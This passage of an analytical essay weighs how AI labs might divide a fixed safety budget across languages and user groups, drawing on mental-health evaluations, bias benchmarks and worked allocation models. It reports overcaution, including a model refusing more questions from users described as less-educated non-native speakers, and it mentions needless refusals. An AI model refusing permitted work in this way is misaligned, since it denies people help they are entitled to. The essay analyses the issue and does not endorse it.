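| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. ChatGPT has since reached 900 million weekly users. If the shares stayed the same, 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users change.

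Rare events are hard to count because even a detector that seldom raises false alarms can flag more false cases than real ones. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 1,200 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 1,000 people, and the measured share is 0.22% instead of the true 0.15%. If it wrongly flags one in 500, the measured share is 0.32%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful number of the real cases.

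OpenAI recruited clinicians to improve ChatGPT's answers. Its Global Physician Network has nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Over several months, more than 170 of them wrote model answers, rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models.

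In difficult conversations, these experts found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 39% fewer about other mental-health problems. OpenAI's automated tests showed a bigger improvement for those other problems. Acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by almost 90%. The two results are compatible because the automated tests used the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians' ratings are probably the better guide, even though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

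OpenAI estimated that, in real conversations, answers falling short of its standards became 65% less common both for suicide and self-harm and for other mental-health problems, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. It did not publish the before-and-after rates. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, a tenfold difference in the number of people affected.

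Even so, the arithmetic shows why a tiny share of users can justify a large budget. Suppose ChatGPT gives a bad answer each week to 5% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning, or 60,000 people. A 65% reduction would spare 39,000 people a week, or about 2 million bad answers a year. If 170 clinicians each worked 100 hours at $100 an hour, they would cost $1.7 million, or 84 cents for each bad answer avoided. A chatbot with a million users and the same rates would avoid about 2,500 bad answers a year for the same money, at around $670 each. (The 5% and the clinicians' hours and pay are invented.)

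The same reasoning works against small languages if each needs its own clinicians. In a language with 20,000 weekly users, 0.15% is 30 people. An Amharic-speaking psychiatrist could read all their conversations but would not have enough cases to measure a modest improvement. Improvements made in English may carry over to Amharic, but OpenAI does not break down its results by language. The 60 countries are also a weak guide to language coverage, because a doctor who has practised in Ethiopia may have reviewed only English answers.

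### Long conversations, in unnamed languages

A person in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours, and OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic now test for this by having a model play the user. At Anthropic, policy experts describe the user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages. The table shows Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, with and without the standing instructions used on claude.ai.

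| Test | API, no instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Disordered eating, single requests | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Child safety, single requests | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, whole conversations | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

Fable 5.1 looks almost perfect on suicide and self-harm when tested with single requests, but without instructions it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations. Anthropic's experts noticed that it sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, though whenever it did, it also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people for support. The company added an instruction on claude.ai to stop these acknowledgements, and this partly worked.

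In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in handling suicide and self-harm and said that updates to the claude.ai instructions had largely dealt with them. In July, it found that Opus 5's answers could be too long for someone who was struggling and sometimes speculated about a diagnosis, so it changed the instructions again. These fixes are quick, but they reach only people who use claude.ai. Anthropic encourages companies that build on the API to add comparable safeguards but doesn't report how many do.

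According to Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Opus 4.1 in 56%. Anthropic's 2026 models scored between 54% and 69% without instructions. Anthropic revises its tests regularly, so these scores may be lower than Opus 4.5's only because the newer tests are harder.

When testing its August 2026 update, OpenAI found that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in simulated conversations about self-harm followed the company's policies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but saw no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

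OpenAI's 90.1% is the share of messages that were acceptable, while Anthropic's 60% is the share of conversations with no failures, so the two figures are not comparable. If each message had an independent 90.1% chance of being acceptable, only 35% of ten-message conversations would have no failures. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real share without failures would be higher.

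How people access a model also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports scores on difficult mental-health prompts of 0.90 for the larger of two new voice models and 0.84 for the smaller. On emotional reliance, the larger model scored 0.82, slightly worse than the previous voice model's 0.88.

Neither company says which languages its simulated conversations use. Anthropic states that its single-request results for child safety, self-harm and disordered eating include all seven languages in its main test, but it makes no such statement about whole conversations. Those conversations may be entirely in English, or the company may have left out the detail.

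The self-harm test appears too small to compare languages anyway, given its margin of error. If the ±14 points is a standard 95% interval, it is what about 50 independent conversations would produce, or about seven per language if they were divided equally among seven languages. Anthropic could have Claude play a distressed user in Hindi at little cost, but someone who knows both Hindi and suicide prevention would have to check that the conversations sounded real and the grades were right.

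Some of the advice is also tied to one country. Anthropic's instructions refer people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American charity. That helpline is of little use to a fifteen-year-old in Lagos.

### Keeping children out, or making rules for them

Anthropic allows only adults on claude.ai, but other companies that meet extra requirements may offer Claude to minors in their own products. OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT under stricter rules.

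Anthropic allows children to use Claude only through other companies' products, which don't automatically include the claude.ai instructions that raised the self-harm score from 60% to 94%. Its best-tested protections for people in distress are therefore in claude.ai, which children are not supposed to use. A business that serves children may write good instructions of its own, and Anthropic's classifiers add some protection, but the published scores don't measure how safe the resulting product is.

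The term "child safety" can also mislead, because Anthropic's tests under that heading largely concern adults who might harm children, for example by seeking help with sexual exploitation. The children these tests protect may never have used a chatbot, and a model could pass every test and still give terrible advice to a lonely fourteen-year-old.

OpenAI's under-18 tests, which it first published in August 2026, measure how the model treats teenage users. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers, encourage age-restricted challenges or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also hides some sensitive content from them, suggests breaks and offers parental controls. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model that OpenAI replaced in August, using difficult examples from production data. Higher scores are better.

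| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

Eating disorders had the lowest score for both models, so it would make sense to spend the next hours of work on them. OpenAI described the new model as broadly comparable to its predecessors, with no statistically significant differences. If that includes the 17-point rise on eating disorders, the test probably had fewer than about 50 prompts, because a change that large would normally be significant in a larger test. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how often teenagers get bad answers.

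Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects more broadly that OpenAI's mental-health tests measure only whether an answer broke the company's policy, not whether it helped the user. A cold answer that gives a helpline number and ends the conversation could pass, even though it might be the wrong answer for a teenager who has told nobody else about the problem.

Stricter rules for young users also depend on identifying them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and age prediction correctly identifies 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, and leave ten teenagers with the adult rules. A lower threshold for flagging users would catch some of those ten but restrict more adults. If the predictor were less accurate in Nigerian English, more Nigerian teenagers would get the adult rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that its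 newer model applies the age limits more consistently, but the model can apply them only to users the system has identified as young.

### What lawsuits can change

Legal pressure grew while OpenAI was doing much of this work. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* the same day. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. By late October, according to TechBriefly, OpenAI had parental controls and was planning age prediction. California also passed a law that month requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law took effect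 in January 2026.

OpenAI also announced in October that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Its August 2026 results again include both.

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lawsuit and the regulators raised the priority of this work. OpenAI was already testing for suicide and self-harm, and some of the clinicians may have started before the suit. The company presents the changes as building on its existing principles.

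Neither lawsuits nor prevalence estimates show how many people ChatGPT has harmed or helped. A lawsuit can reveal in detail what happened to one person. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million counts people who showed signs of suicidal planning, and many of them were probably already planning suicide before they opened ChatGPT. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would need to publish how often ChatGPT's answers fall short and study what happens to people afterwards.

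If a lab set its priorities by legal risk, it would favour people whose families can find a lawyer and a court willing to hear them, which for an American company mostly means Americans. The family of a teenager in Addis Ababa who got a dangerous answer in Amharic would find it much harder to sue. Courts are also more likely to hear about dangerous answers than needless refusals, so legal pressure could make a model too cautious with people who would have benefited from talking. But a lawsuit over a rare failure may reveal a problem that the company's own tests missed, and a fix made because of an American case can protect users everywhere.

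### Who is protected from hate

People can also need protection from what a chatbot writes for someone else. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse to produce hateful text about some groups more reliably than about others. Its test, MiJaBench, has 43,961 adversarial prompts in English and Portuguese about 16 groups. The English prompts cover 13 groups and the Portuguese prompts cover nine, with about 2,000 prompts for each group in each language. The researchers ran all the prompts on 14 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Three LLM judges voted on each answer, and they agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time.

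The harmless response rate differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups within the same model. The largest models in the study had their highest rates for Black people, at least 15 points above their average in English, and their rates for people with physical disabilities were 7 to 20 points below average. Their rates were also much higher for Mexicans than for Chinese people, although both groups are frequent targets of xenophobia. For the groups that appear in both languages, the next table shows the difference in percentage points from the average for all models in that language.

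| Target of the hateful request | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The groups rank in a similar order in both languages, but the gap between the best and worst protected is 20 points in English and nine in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that models learned the priorities of American public debate from English data and apply them less strongly in Portuguese. This is plausible, but the Portuguese prompts began with hateful texts from a different collection, which could explain some of the difference.

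The comparison between groups has a similar weakness. The researchers describe the attacks as identical apart from the target, but they started from different hateful texts for each group. If the texts about disabled people were subtler than those about Black people, models would have had more trouble recognising them as hateful. Using the same prompt and changing only the group's name would be a cleaner test, though some insults make sense for only one group.

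Brito and colleagues also report that the gap between groups is wider in larger models. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the average harmless response rate rose from 2% to 16%, reaching 31% for Black people but only 7% and 8% for people with mental and physical disabilities. The gap grew mostly because the smallest model's rates were all close to 2%. Rates at least doubled even for the groups that the largest model protected least.

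The most useful result for a lab with limited hours is that safety training on some groups can also protect others. The researchers trained a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its harmless response rate on prompts about Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%. A lab may therefore not need a full set of safety data for every group, which would be hard to produce. A team with 300 hours to cover sixteen groups in English, Hindi and Amharic would have about six hours for each combination of group and language, and those sixteen don't include Ethiopia's ethnic groups. But the researchers didn't test harmless prompts, so the trained model may also have started refusing ordinary questions about the groups it was meant to protect.

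All 14 models are now old, and the prompts were designed to defeat safeguards, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current chatbots produce hate. Newer results don't show whether the gaps remain. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.982 on difficult hate prompts, but this single score covers all targets and could hide differences like those Brito and colleagues found.

### Less schooling or weaker English

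A model can also treat users differently because of how they write or what they reveal about themselves. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on factual questions accompanied by an invented biography of the person asking. The models tended to be less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions attributed to less educated non-native speakers, compared with about 4% of questions without a biography.

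This is good evidence about those three models, but they date from 2023 and 2024. The experiment also introduced users with biographies, which real users rarely provide, so it doesn't show how models react to spelling mistakes or dialect alone.

Anthropic's bias test for its newer models uses short stories about people of different ages, races or social classes and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was right 100% of the time when the story didn't contain the answer and 89.9% of the time when it did. A model could do well on this test and still give worse answers to people who write in broken English.

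Labs could repeat the 2024 experiment on current models fairly cheaply, because the questions have known answers and don't need expert graders. The result would matter for Amharic speakers who switch to English to get better answers, because they may still not get the same answers as fluent English speakers.

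## Rules for dividing a fixed budget, and what fairness requires

Even a lab that knew the size, failure rate and severity for every group would need a rule for dividing its budget. The example in this section uses invented numbers throughout. A chatbot has three groups of users, and its maker has 100 units of safety work to divide among them. (A unit could be three of the team's 300 hours.)

| Group | Users | Failures a year per 1,000 users | Severity | Harm a year without safety work |
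|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 million | 1 | 1 | 80,000 |
| B | 15 million | 4 | 1 | 60,000 |
| C | 5 million | 10 | 2 | 100,000 |

Harm is the number of failures multiplied by their severity, so each failure in group C counts double. The work has diminishing returns:

remaining harm = sum over groups of n × s × r × exp(−x/20)

Here n is the number of users, s the severity, r the failure rate and x the number of units the lab spends on the group. The last factor is the share of the harm that remains, which is 37% after 20 units and 14% after 40. Each block of 20 units therefore prevents 37% as much harm as the block before it.

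The next table compares four ways to divide the budget. Risk means failures a year per 1,000 users, weighted by severity.

| Rule | Units for A / B / C | Remaining harm | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of users | 80 / 15 / 5 | 107,700 | 0.02 | 1.89 | 15.58 |
| Equal split | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 45,300 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 3.78 |
| Least total harm | 33.8 / 28.0 / 38.2 | 44,400 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 2.96 |
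| Equal risk per user | 4.1 / 31.9 / 64.0 | 81,400 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Splitting by users leaves more than twice as much harm as an equal split, because the last units spent on A prevent little harm. Moving 20 of them to C would increase harm in A by about 2,500 and reduce harm in C by 49,200.

The equal split does almost as well as the best one, but only because the three groups start with similar amounts of harm. Suppose the chatbot also had 100 small groups of 10,000 users each, with the same failure rate and severity as C. An equal split would give every group about one unit and reduce total harm from 260,000 to 247,700. The least-harm rule would give the small groups nothing and reduce total harm to 64,400.

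An equal split doesn't make people equally safe either. Users in C have 20 times the risk of users in A both before and after the lab does its work. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* points out that health inequalities persist between groups even in societies that assure everyone access to care.

### Spending where the next unit prevents most

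The lab finds the least-harm split by giving each unit in turn to the group where it would prevent the most harm. In this example, a unit removes about a twentieth of a group's remaining harm, so the next unit should go to the group with the most harm remaining.

The lab therefore starts with C. After 4.5 units, the harm in C has fallen from 100,000 to 80,000, the same as in A. The lab then spends 5.8 units on each of these groups, which brings both down to 60,000, level with B. It divides the remaining 84 units equally, and every group ends with about 14,800. The same result comes from a formula, with harm in thousands:

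x = 20 × ln(starting harm / 14.8)

For C this gives 20 × ln(100/14.8), or 38.2 units, where 14.8 is the level at which the three amounts add up to 100. The rule gives nothing to any group that starts below that level, including the 100 small groups.

Economists have used the same idea to divide public money. *Optimal allocations to heterogeneous agents with an application to stimulus checks* (2022) ranks every possible next payment to each kind of recipient by how much good it would do. The government then makes the payments in that order until the money runs out. A lab could rank blocks of testing hours the same way, and if its budget grew, it would continue down the same list.

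The rule is only as good as the curves behind it. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples among groups. They assume that a group's error falls as a power of the number of examples from that group, plus a term for the total number of examples from all groups. The split with the lowest average error is then:

share for a group ∝ (population share × σ²)^(1/(p + 1))

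Here σ² measures how much the group depends on its own examples, and p is how fast those examples reduce its error. If σ² is the same for all groups and p is 1, the shares follow the square roots of the group sizes. Groups with 80%, 15% and 5% of users would get 59%, 26% and 15% of the examples. So even a lab that cared only about the average user should give small groups a larger share of the examples than their share of users.

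Rolf and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including skin images and book reviews. Across a wide middle range of splits, the average error hardly changed, but the errors of individual groups often changed considerably. This suggests that a lab can sometimes protect a small group much better with little harm to everyone else. In one experiment, the researchers estimated the curves from a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books. They then chose the split that should minimise the error of whichever group was worse off. On average, that group's error was lower than under an equal or a proportional split, and the overall error was no higher. But the results varied between trials, and quite different curves could fit the same data.

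*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also warns against assuming the shape of the curve of returns from additional labels. In three datasets, a second extra label on the same item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed number of labels over many items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14. The paper treats the advantage of spreading labels as better established than any general law of diminishing returns.

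Groups can also differ in how much they gain from extra work. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that more training data from a group is crucial to a model's performance for that group in some cases and makes no difference in others. The paper warns that companies could misuse this finding to justify not investing in marginalised groups.

A lab should be careful with that argument, as the example shows. Suppose work in C is half as effective, perhaps because few testers speak the language, so that 40 units achieve what 20 did before. The least-harm rule then gives C more units, 43.5 instead of 38.2, because C still has so much harm left to prevent. C's share shrinks only when the work becomes very ineffective, falling to 18.8 units at a tenth of the original effectiveness.

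### When work on one group protects the others

Safety training in English often carries over to other languages, but the example so far has assumed that work on one group does nothing for the others. Suppose instead that half of each unit spent on A also protects B and C.

| Rule | Units for A / B / C | Harm left without transfer | Harm left with half transferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of users | 80 / 15 / 5 | 107,700 | 15,800 |
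| Equal split | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 45,300 | 28,200 |
| Least total harm, with transfer | about 94 / 0 / 6 | – | 13,500 |

Splitting the budget by users is now much better than splitting it equally, although it was much worse before. The first unit spent on A prevents about 8,000 in total (4,000 in A, 1,500 in B and 2,500 in C), while the first unit spent on C prevents only 5,000. The lab keeps spending on A long after A's own users have stopped gaining much, because the work still helps the other two groups.

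Splitting by users and splitting equally tie when about 30% of the work on A transfers. Below that, the equal split is better. A lab that wants to defend spending nearly everything on English therefore has to measure transfer separately for each language. If half of the work on A reached B but none reached C, splitting by users would leave 83,200 and an equal split would leave 38,900. The best split, about 52/6/42, would leave 30,300.

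Research on other language tasks mostly favours spreading the budget. In *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems*, Debnath, Rajabi and colleagues (2021) took a model already trained in English and divided 4,500 further examples in different ways. The average score outside English was 72.3 when one language got all the examples, 74.5 when three languages shared them, and 78.7 when each language got 500. The gap between the best and worst languages was 17 to 19 points with the concentrated budgets and 11 with the equal split.

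Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) came closer to the least-harm rule in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*. They trained models to find names in Indian-language and English text, and assigned each new example to whichever of seven training languages was expected to produce the largest gain across ten target languages, including gains from transfer between languages. The resulting split was close to equal. With 1,000 examples, one model scored 73.6 under this method, 74.1 under an exactly equal split and 60.4 with English examples alone. Using 10,000 English examples raised its score only to 70.5. The paper reports that its method beat the equal split in five of six comparisons, but its published scores show three wins, one tie and two losses.

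Neither experiment measured safety, and refusals may transfer between languages better than the ability to find names. The models were also much weaker than current ones. Still, both results show that a lab can't assume English work will carry over to other languages well enough to justify concentrating on English.

Transfer also depends on the kind of work. Even where training in English carries over well to other languages, red-teaming in English may reveal little about threats that only an Amharic speaker would recognise. The lab may therefore need to divide its budget one way for training and another way for red-teaming.

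### A different rule for misuse

A budget for preventing misuse should be split differently, because attackers can choose the weakest language. Suppose the failure rates in the example are also the rates at which the model helps attackers, and that its help is equally useful in every language. To reduce the highest rate, the lab should spend on C until its rate falls to B's, then on both until their rates fall to A's, and then on all three.

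The misuse split gives 8.7 units to A, 36.5 to B and 54.8 to C, and leaves a rate of 0.65 per 1,000 in every language. Splitting by users would leave a rate of 7.8 per 1,000 in C, twelve times as high. But the misuse split leaves 67,800 ordinary harms to users, compared with 44,400 under the least-harm split.

A lab can compromise between the two aims. A split of 26.2/27.7/46.1 could bring every rate down to 1 per 1,000 or lower, leaving harm to users at 46,600. In this example, accepting 5% more ordinary harm removes much of the weakness that an attacker could exploit.

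### Least total harm and the people it leaves behind

In health care, the closest equivalent to the least-harm rule is cost-effectiveness analysis, which divides a treatment's cost by the total years of life it would give everyone, adjusted for quality. A health system that followed this analysis alone would fund the treatments that gave the most healthy life for the money. The rule is utilitarian in that it ranks treatments by their total benefit, regardless of who receives it.

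John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats society as if it were one person. You may accept a loss today for a larger gain next year, but under utilitarianism one person can bear the loss while someone else gets the gain. *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* (Badano, 2017) applies the objection to health care. Cost-effectiveness can favour a small benefit for each of many people over a large benefit for each of a few, so individuals make sacrifices for the sake of a group.

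In the example, too, the least-harm split leaves each group with the same total of 14,800, but C has a sixteenth as many people as A, so each person in C faces sixteen times the risk of each person in A. Whenever groups respond to safety work in the same way, this rule leaves members of smaller groups at greater risk.

Defenders can reply that the rule counts everyone equally. Someone with an equal chance of becoming any of the 100 million users would face an average risk of 0.44 per 1,000 under the least-harm split, compared with 0.81 under equal risk, so she would have a good reason to choose the first. The reply is weaker for a user who already knows she is in group C, because nobody asked her to agree to the gamble.

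### Giving priority to the worse off

A lab can keep adding up harm but count it more heavily for people at higher risk. If h is the risk per user, the lab minimises:

sum over groups of n × h^ρ

When ρ is 1, this is the total harm. When ρ is 2, a person with twice the risk counts four times as much. As ρ grows, the group with the highest risk dominates the sum, and the lab moves units to it until the risks are nearly equal. The solution shows this directly:

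x = 20 × [ln(starting risk) + ln(n)/ρ − constant]

The constant makes the units add up to 100. Group size matters only through ln(n)/ρ, which shrinks towards zero as ρ grows.

| ρ | Units for A / B / C | Remaining harm | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8 / 28.0 / 38.2 | 44,400 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 18.9 / 29.9 / 51.1 | 52,200 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 10.0 / 31.1 / 58.9 | 66,400 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
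| Very large | 4.1 / 31.9 / 64.0 | 81,400 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Khanuja and colleagues use a similar exponent, but apply it to the number of speakers. With an exponent of 1, each language counts in proportion to its speakers, and with an exponent of 0, all languages count the same. Values in between are a convenient compromise, but the method doesn't account for how much danger anyone is in. A lab that divided the example's budget in proportion to the square root of group size, an exponent of 0.5, would leave 68,300.

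Rawls's own view is close to the bottom row of the table. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, apply it to choosing between models and recommend the one with the best result in its worst language. This choice can lower the average only slightly. On a grammar task, the model XLM-R had the highest average, 72.6, but scored only 15.9 in its worst language, while MMTE averaged 72.3 and scored 43.1 in its worst. They also point out that choosing by the worst result is a cautious strategy for someone who doesn't know how much weight each language will deserve in future.

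Always helping the worst-off group is harder to defend when that group is very difficult to help. Suppose work in C had only a tenth of its usual effect. A lab following this rule would spend all 100 units there, and the risk in C would fall only from 20 to 12. The total remaining harm would be 200,700, compared with 109,200 under the least-harm rule. A moderate value of ρ avoids this extreme, but no calculation can show whether it should be 2 or 3.

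Even a mild preference for the worse off can increase the total number of failures. Going from ρ = 1 to ρ = 2 prevents about 8,400 failures in B and C but adds 16,200 in A. The people in A who suffer those extra failures may reasonably ask why theirs count for less. The best answer is probably that a person in A still faces a quarter of the risk that a person in C does.

An annotation experiment shows a similar trade-off. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used 200 human ratings to correct a model's estimates of how different groups judge sarcasm. Its method collected more of the ratings from Black evaluators, whose judgments the model estimated least accurately, and gave the best result for them. But an even spread did slightly better on average across all ethnic groups. When the researchers grouped people by age instead, the model's errors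 were similar across groups, and the even spread was better for every group. Targeting therefore makes sense only when a lab has evidence that one group is worse off.

### Equal risk and levelling down

Some researchers treat equality itself as the goal. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's errors across languages, so a model that performed equally badly in every language would count as fair.

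Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it applies to the example. If the lab spent nothing on A, 27.7 units on B and 59.9 on C, everyone's risk would be exactly 1. A lab that cared only about equality would have no reason to spend the remaining 12.4 units, although dividing them equally would make everyone safer.

With a smaller budget of 50 units, the lab could reduce the risk in B and C only to 2.6, while the risk in A would stay at 1 without any work. The lab could then equalize the risks only by making A more dangerous, so aiming for equality could give it a reason to do harm. A rule that gives priority to the worse off avoids this because it would spend all 50 units on B and C and leave the risk in A unchanged.

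Egalitarians can answer that equality is one value among several, so they need not support changes that make some people worse off and nobody better off. They can also argue that a gap is itself harmful, for instance because it signals to Amharic speakers that their safety matters less. This is a good reason to narrow a gap, but it does little to justify increasing total harm from 44,400 to 81,400. Choudhury and Deshpande consider equal accuracy a desirable long-term aim, but warn that insisting on it now could mean choosing a worse model overall.

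### A guaranteed minimum

A lab could instead promise that nobody's risk will exceed a fixed level, then use the rest of its budget to reduce total harm. In the example, if the maximum risk is 2, the lab would split its budget 29.9/24.1/46.1 and total harm would be 46,000, only 1,600 more than the lowest possible total. Lowering the maximum to 1 would raise total harm to 63,100. No split can bring everyone's risk below 0.81.

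Lucas and colleagues support such a minimum for the most serious harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons. For harms tied to a particular culture, they would let the affected communities decide what counts as harmful. This addresses the concern that a universal standard would impose one culture's values on others, though communities can disagree among themselves.

The number of languages is a bigger problem. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) argue in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* that the world has too many languages and cultures for anyone to build complete fairness datasets for all of them. Budgets are limited in the same way. Reducing the risk in each of the 100 small groups from 20 to 2 would take 46 units per group, or 4,600 in total, to protect a million people.

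Transfer could let the lab keep the promise within its budget. If half of the work on A also protected the small groups, the 94 units that the lab spends on A in that case would cut their risk to about 1.9 without any work in their languages. But the lab would have to test the model in those languages to know whether this had happened. Lucas and colleagues suggest starting with about 20 languages in which many people already use the models, which is more realistic than promising a minimum for 7,000.

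A minimum should also cover helpfulness, because a model that refused every request in C would satisfy any limit on risk. The lab therefore needs to limit over-refusal and, ideally, the Safety Cost that Yoon and colleagues measured.

### Proportion to payment

Suppose A brings in 90% of the revenue, B 9% and C 1%. Dividing the budget in these proportions leaves 134,300, the worst result in the example. Companies may still prefer this split, because paying customers fund the safety work and can leave if it is poor.

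Choudhury and Deshpande describe a related libertarian position, in which each language's weight is proportional to the resources that went into training the model. They contrast it with the view that people should not lose out because of luck, such as speaking a language very different from English. On that view, a gap between languages may be fair if it reflects how much work people have put into a language, but not if it reflects the language's grammar or script. This distinction is hard to apply to Amharic, whose speakers have produced fewer datasets largely because they have had less money.

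Crooked Timber's *Justice in health care* (2004) explains a test by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin that still bases spending on what people would pay but removes some of the effects of luck. Under this test, a society should spend on health care roughly what its members would choose to spend on insurance if they started with fair shares of wealth and knew what good doctors know about risks and costs, but not their own chances of falling ill.

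The equivalent for a chatbot is to ask what protection people would buy if they all had the same amount of money and didn't know whether they would belong to A, B or C. People who cared only about their average risk would choose the least-harm split. More cautious people would choose a higher value of ρ or insist on a minimum. Almost nobody would choose to spend only 1% of the budget on C. Once everyone has basic protection, payment can still justify extra services, such as stricter filters for a bank.

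None of this helps people who are harmed without using the product, such as villagers threatened by someone using a chatbot, because they have paid nothing.

### Not offering the product

A lab that can't meet its minimum in a language could decline to offer the chatbot in that language. If it withdrew from C, the 100,000 would disappear, and the best split of the budget between A and B would leave 11,400. By this measure, withdrawal is better than every other option.

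Withdrawal looks so good because the formula counts harm and leaves out benefits. It reduces total harm by 33,000 compared with the least-harm split, but it takes the product away from 5 million people. Withdrawing makes things worse if the benefit each of them gets from a year's use is more than about 1/150 of the harm from one failure of severity 1. Many people would probably gain more than that from a tool that helped them study or write letters. The case for withdrawal is stronger for a companion chatbot aimed at teenagers than for a translation tool.

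The people in C may not be safer either. Lucas and colleagues warn that needless refusals push users towards less regulated alternatives, and withdrawing a product could do the same. Others would switch to English, and any harm they suffered would no longer appear in the company's figures for C.

The risks of offering an untested product are familiar from medicine. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* compares gaps in red-teaming with two cases in which doctors used products on people whom testing had left out. Drug trials excluded women, and pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, can be less accurate on darker skin. The remedy was to widen the testing, since refusing to treat women would have been absurd.

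A lab has options between full release and no release. It could label a language as untested, offer it for translation but not for medical advice, or block the riskiest uses until native speakers have checked them. Lucas and colleagues recommend that when a model falls short of a safety threshold in a language, its documentation should clearly state the limitation. A warning is much cheaper than testing, so a company might be tempted to leave it up for years. That would be harder if the company published a date for the first proper test.

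### Publishing reasons and hearing appeals

Reasonable people hold each of these positions, and better data won't make them all agree. Health systems faced the same kind of disagreement decades ago. The bioethicist Rid notes that the philosopher Norman Daniels's theory of justice can distinguish just from unjust inequalities in health, but gives little practical guidance when resources are especially scarce.

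Daniels answered with a procedure. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argues that people who can't agree on principles may still agree on a fair way to decide. According to Badano, Daniels uses three conflicts to show why principles alone are not enough, and the example contains all of them:

- **Priority against total benefit:** whether to choose ρ = 1 or something higher.
- **Many small benefits against a few large ones:** whether enough minor failures in A can outweigh a few grave ones in C.
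- **Fair chances against best results:** whether B should accept getting no units at all because work on A will probably protect it.

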